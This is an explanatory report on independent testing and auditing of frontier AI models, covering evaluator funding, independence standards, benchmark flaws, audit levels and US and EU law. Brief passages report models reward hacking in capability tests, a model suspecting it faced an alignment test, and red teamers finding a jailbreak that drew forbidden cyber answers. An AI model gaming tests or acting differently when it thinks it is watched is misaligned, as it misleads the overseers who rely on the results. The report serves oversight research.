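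This method also tends to favour companies that disclose more. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company took part in the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, and those five companies also have the five highest overall scores. If answering had nothing to do with a company's rank, the chance of this would be one in 126. Perhaps more careful companies are also more willing to answer questions, or perhaps their answers gave the experts more to credit. The index can't separate these explanations, so a low grade could partly reflect silence. (Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, by only 0.01 points.)

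FAR.AI's leaderboard covers four of the companies on the index, and the two rankings are consistent. Anthropic scored 2.66 on the index, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. Google's score was close to OpenAI's, but FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for Google's model and none for OpenAI's. A customer worried mainly about misuse could not have predicted that gap from the index scores.

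### Can a correct score measure the wrong thing?

An outsider can also confirm a score that has little to do with safety. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six benchmarks of situational safety in November. In these tests, a model sees a picture and a request and must recognise whether the situation is dangerous. For example, keeping a bonfire going is fine in a fire pit but dangerous next to trees.

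In the chat part of the MSSBench benchmark, the dangerous pictures tended to be larger. A rule that labelled a picture unsafe if its longest side was over 640 pixels, and safe otherwise, was correct in 82.3% of the 1,200 cases. Barrios and Barrios also tested seven commercial models, and only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule, with 88.4%. A developer could therefore have reported a score of 82% on this test, and an outsider could have reproduced it exactly, without either learning whether the model understood danger.

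The leading models apparently did not use picture size. Barrios and Barrios made a corrected version of the test, with 88 pairs of safe and unsafe scenes, on which the size rule did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on it, and another commercial model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 81.8%, the same as before. Nobody could have told from the original scores whether the models used size, because a model that had learned the size rule would have done about as well.

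On the other five benchmarks, rules based on picture size were right at most 58.2% of the time. One of these benchmarks, HoliSafe, has a different weakness because the wording of the request often reveals the answer. Barrios and Barrios removed the pictures and asked 14 open models to judge the requests alone. The median model still rated a dangerous case as riskier than a safe one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score on HoliSafe is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise danger in a picture.

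A model that correctly labels a scene as unsafe may still ignore the danger when answering a question about it. In one MSSBench case, a user standing on a railway track asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. When the researchers asked LFM2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, to label the scene, it correctly answered "unsafe". When they asked the user's question without mentioning safety, it explained shutter speeds and did not mention the track. Recent models also often classify prompts as likely tests, so good behaviour even in a realistic test may not carry over to ordinary use.

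## Who should run the tests, and under what rules?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 developers' system cards to the organisations that ran them and found that developers had run 68% of them themselves. The remaining 166 or so average about two per card. The same outside evaluators keep appearing in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to assess.

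EvalEval found that the developer was the only source for just 0.8% of results on public safety benchmarks. Customers can often find a third party's score for how a model handles harmful requests, but the developer is the only source of results for about two-thirds of the tests in the model's system card.

A small set of charities, companies and governments also supplies much of the funding for outside evaluators, a concentration that chance alone would not produce. Two evaluators with the same main donor can still do honest work, but if they agree, readers have less reason to treat their findings as independent evidence. The study could count only disclosed funding, so the actual ties may be closer.

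### Standard tests before release

Since 1997 Euro NCAP, an independent programme, has crashed new cars under a standard protocol and published ratings, so buyers don't have to rely on manufacturers' own tests. A Volvo earned the top rating five months after manufacturers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to do so. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings increase sales.

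Under an AI version of this scheme, a developer would give independent testers access to a nearly final model at least a week before release. The testers would run standard benchmarks with fixed settings and commit beforehand to publishing the results on launch day. If a developer thought the standard harness hurt its model's performance, it could ask for a second run in its own harness, and the testers would publish both scores.

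This would remove most of the protocol differences between developers, and nobody could withdraw a bad score after seeing it. A developer could still test many versions in private first. If the developer chose which benchmarks the testers ran, it could leave out the ones its model fails, so the testers would need to choose the core tests.

The model tested before release may also differ from the one customers later get, as happened with the two versions of o3. Crash testers can buy a car from a dealer, and AI testers could similarly repeat some tests through an ordinary customer account after launch. With 1,000 prompts each time, a rise in unsafe replies from 2% to 4% would be about 2.6 standard errors, enough to justify a closer look.

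The main drawbacks are the testers' wages and a week's delay, which matters to companies racing to release models. Getting developers to take part is a harder problem, since one that expects a poor result has good reason to stay out. People would notice its absence if its rivals joined, but it may not lose many customers. Governments and other large buyers could apply more pressure by refusing to buy models without independent results.

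A government can also run the tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new US programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process both pictures and text. A government tester doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it can have political interests, as the dispute over CAISI's DeepSeek results illustrates.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

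*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should check developers' safety claims using non-public information, such as governance records, training details and staff interviews. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit relies on trust.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
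| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller picture of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An audit could catch selective reporting that no leaderboard host would notice. If a developer tested ten versions of a model and published only the best score, the other nine results would probably be in its internal records. An auditor at AAL-1 might never see those records. Even at AAL-2, the auditor would have to trust that the developer hadn't deleted any.

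Audits need people who understand both AI and the company's business, and few such people exist. Brundage and colleagues list building a competent auditing profession among the most urgent problems. An audit can go out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes the model, so they want each conclusion to expire when its assumptions stop being true. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but would also gain from more demand for it.

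A researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, who posts as Buck, objects that proposals like this one combine two jobs that need different skills. Testers produce facts, for example by attacking a model 1,000 times, while assessors weigh facts that mostly come from the company. Buck sees little reason for the same organisation to do both.

Buck also notes that if an assessor reads confidential documents and publishes only the conclusion that things look fine, readers can't follow the reasoning. Financial auditors partly avoid this problem because the company publishes its accounts and the auditor vouches for them. A safety auditor could likewise vouch for specific published figures, such as the numbers of prompts, attempts and harmful replies, instead of announcing that a model is acceptable. Readers could then judge for themselves whether the test was strong enough.

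### Can evaluators be independent of companies they depend on?

An outside evaluator needs access to the model and often needs the developer's money. The standard warning is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of Enron, a very valuable client. Both companies collapsed after Enron's fraud came out.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that is meant to set out what independence requires. The Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* web page of Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum. The standard covers access to the model, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information.

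SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, explains how it applies these conditions. It asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters. It sometimes charges companies for the cost of a test and discloses whether it was paid, but it never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers can read a draft of the report and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio's access was too limited to support a conclusion, it says so in its public report.

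These rules prevent the crudest kinds of influence, but evaluators can have other ties to developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve members are tied to one another and to the AI industry through donors and personnel. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in AEF-1 itself. Its employment check does not cover people who recently left a developer, past consultants or anyone with a pending job offer. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also cannot stop a developer from rewarding a favorable report with access to its next model.

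Bak-Coleman shows that someone with a serious conflict of interest could follow the rules, but not that any evaluator has softened a result. Some of the gaps are easy to close. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, which would address conflicts involving recent employees and most job offers. They also want standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

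There is good experimental evidence that payment rules matter, though it comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several rules at once, so their results don't show which mattered most.

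Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund for AI. The leading companies would pay into it, and the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would get it started. A shared fund would make an evaluator's report less dependent on any one developer's money. But if the association also decided who received grants, evaluators would still have to please the industry as a whole, so developers should not appoint the fund's administrators.

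A fund would not solve the problem of access. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest that evaluators should be able to publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information. They would have a neutral arbitrator make binding decisions in disputes over access.

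An evaluator could go further and give a low score to any company that refuses access, but Buck is unsure about this. If evaluators score an uncooperative company on their best guess, a company with something to hide does better by staying silent. But if they assume the worst, people inside the company can see that the score is wrong and stop taking it seriously. Some Google DeepMind staff reacted that way when the website AI Lab Watch marked the company down on security because it had disclosed little. A finding of "insufficient evidence" avoids both problems, provided that leaderboards display it as prominently as a bad score.

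### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares such arrangements to on-site inspection in nuclear power, and notes that most outside evaluators have never had access to developers' live internal systems. Embedded evaluators could see tests that a company leaves out of its system cards. They could also become friendly with the people they are checking, which is one reason to rotate them.

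The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that each developer should use several evaluators, give them full editorial control and let them report their disagreements. It also says that a developer should not own or govern its evaluators or have other significant business with them. This last condition could exclude many large consultancies, which also earn money by helping customers adopt the developers' models. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, and that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators.

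Independence also depends on who controls access to the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in an international exercise to test AI agents. Kenya got access to the models through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. If access ended with the exercise, Kenya's evaluators could not repeat a surprising result or test the next version.

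### Do developers get more out of their own models?

Developers argue that outsiders often test models badly. They have a point, since settings and software can change a score considerably, and the Singapore institute's first GSM8K result was more than six points too low. OpenAI now advises outside evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. It asks those who measure capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding harness, and to explain how they checked for errors.

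People can find some of those errors only by reading what the model did. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 first suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. A developer that wants to advertise a capable model has little incentive to look for such mistakes.

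Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might lead its developers to block its release. The model answered correctly. But in 52% of these trials, and none of the comparison trials, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have published the reassuring result without this caveat. OpenAI gives METR and Apollo access to the model's reasoning where they need it.

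A developer brings expertise to a safety test of its own model, but it has an incentive not to test hard, because the more harmful behaviour it provokes, the worse its product looks. Outsiders can also be very good at provoking such behaviour. AISI's red teamers used Codex to build their own attack software for GPT-5.5, and found a single method that drew forbidden answers to every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It makes sense for the developer to provide technical help and for someone else to run the attack and decide when to stop.

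OpenAI's principles are useful advice on how to run and report a test, and evaluators mainly need extra time to follow them. Their main weakness is that OpenAI still decides whether an outside test happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% for its provisions on replication by third parties. In the framework, OpenAI promised outside tests only if it thought them necessary and feasible, and made no general commitment to have its results replicated. OpenAI published its principles five months later without adding such a commitment. The principles also leave open how outsiders should test for misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend.

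### Keeping secrets on both sides

Developers worry that outsiders will leak a model's weights or trade secrets, and evaluators worry that developers will copy their test prompts. In a report that Google supported, RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, described the security risks of different kinds of access and how to control them. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. Secrecy is therefore rarely a good reason to refuse every outside test, though it can justify restrictions such as letting only two named auditors read a document in the company's office.

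Technology can keep evaluators' prompts hidden from developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. This would fix a weakness of hidden test sets, which normally reach the developer's servers when a host tests a closed model. The partners published their method but no score. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and AISI used GPT-2 and five rows of a public data set in place of a leading model and a secret benchmark. The methods work on a small scale but have not yet produced a public safety score that a customer could use.

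### What should an evaluator publish?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Kenya, published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* on 24 July 2026 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). *Best practice* advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's replies and the judge's decisions, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all settings, including whether the safeguards were on. An evaluator who did this would supply nearly everything that EvalEval found missing from published scores.

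The network also recommends that evaluators try out prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of a benchmark's items, then report a score from the rest. This prevents them from tuning the test to the scored items, but it makes the score less precise. If a model gives unsafe replies to 2% of prompts, the standard error is about 0.6 points with 500 prompts and 1.25 points with the 125 that remain after a 75/25 split. For a small safety benchmark, an evaluator may do better to tune on a different set of prompts.

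To catch faults in how a provider serves a model, the network advises evaluators to check that early results roughly match scores published by the developer or others, and to investigate large differences. This is sensible, but it could make outside tests less independent. An evaluator who looks for mistakes only when the scores differ will tend to end up agreeing with the developer, even if the developer was wrong. Publishing both the first score and the corrected one would let readers see how much the investigation changed the result.

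The document also does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents or tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up much of what safety leaderboards measure. Much of its advice on records would still apply to them. The US equivalent, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and covers automated benchmark tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a first draft until 31 March 2026, and the network was still citing that draft in its July document.

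Canada's post in the AAIMES Network series advises evaluators to withhold dangerous questions and answers, working jailbreaks, and enough of the test items to prevent contamination. It says they should still tell the public how they built and checked the data. The post distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and developers, who may need details of a weakness to fix it.

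Giving a developer the full test details can make a leaderboard unreliable, because the developer may fix only the model's responses to the exact prompts used. SecureBio therefore gives developers overall statistics and keeps a separate set of questions that it shares with nobody. An evaluator that finds a dangerous weakness should still report it in full, but it then has to remove those prompts from the ranking, or at least stop treating a better score on them as evidence of a safer model.

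Ganhotra would put the burden on whoever publishes the score, and would apply the rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail" to companies' internal benchmarks too. OpenAI, for example, advertised a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for its predecessor, without describing how it had built or checked the test. Ganhotra writes about coding, but the rule would be at least as useful for safety, where more tests are internal. The rule depends on someone having carried out an audit, and the auditor of a secret safety test needs permission to see the items.

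The countries in the network agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the questions they had not settled include what to share and how flexible a standard report should be.

### Reporting flaws without an invitation

All these arrangements start with someone who has an agreement with the developer or a place on a leaderboard. But ordinary users and unaffiliated researchers discover many flaws by chance. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, programmes at each developer for receiving the reports, and a shared system for passing them to other affected companies. The programmes would include a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers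 who test in good faith. Speakers at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for legal protection.

Developers would have to pay staff to separate reports of real flaws from mistaken and duplicate ones. A more serious objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow established practices. Investigators could then check whether someone had followed them.

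Flaw reports can't be used to rank models, because a model with 40 reports may have more users than one with ten. But one confirmed report can disprove a claim that no known attack works. A leaderboard could show that report next to the standard score, as RobustBench does with the strongest attack on each classifier.

### What does the law require?

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

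According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditors will check whether a company complied with the law and followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company that promised a weak test and ran it could pass. The auditors would catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but they might not catch one whose attack success rate is low because its attacks were poor.

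California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Illinois largely copied, do not require these audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how much they were involved, so a developer could apparently comply by saying that it used none.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith. Because the law defines a catastrophe as roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, a developer could break it by making up a score on a bioweapons test, but probably not by making up a score for toxic language. General laws against deceiving customers might still apply. The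 courts would have to decide whether an accurate score is misleading when a developer hides nine worse ones.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements in a developer's safety documents. The state has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they look early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Because so few evaluators are available, companies could often use the second exception as an excuse.

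Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds every provider. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a company that gives misleading information in response to a formal request. This protects the regulator more than it protects leaderboard readers. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes a draft rule that would give the Commission's evaluators access to model weights and to anything the provider's own employees can use.

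Some laws offer incentives instead of imposing duties. California will let evaluators apply for official recognition, but won't require developers to hire them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved organisations, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This gives developers a reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the easiest evaluator. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people, and the incentive to seek an easy evaluator supports that concern. A court should at least learn which version the evaluator tested and what the tests left out.

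### Who can afford outside testing?

The Every Eval Ever team estimates that simple tests cost at most about $1.60 per result. Audits and agent tests cost far more, and a fixed cost is hardest on small companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 10% from one that earns $10 million.

Legislators have mostly dealt with this by exempting smaller developers. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Illinois requires audits only of large developers. These exemptions leave a gap if a small company releases a dangerous model. If the model's weights are public, though, a leaderboard's host or a government institute can test it without charging the developer.

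By the same figures, the penalties seem too small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is also 0.2% of revenue, and for the largest developers the share is much smaller. Skipping an audit could cost less than paying for one, although a public case would damage the company's reputation.

Strict rules can also exclude small evaluators. A university laboratory may be unable to pay for the secure offices, background checks, insurance and state registration that a global consultancy can afford. Without a shared fund to cover these costs, rules meant to guarantee independence could leave testing to the firms that do the most other business with developers.
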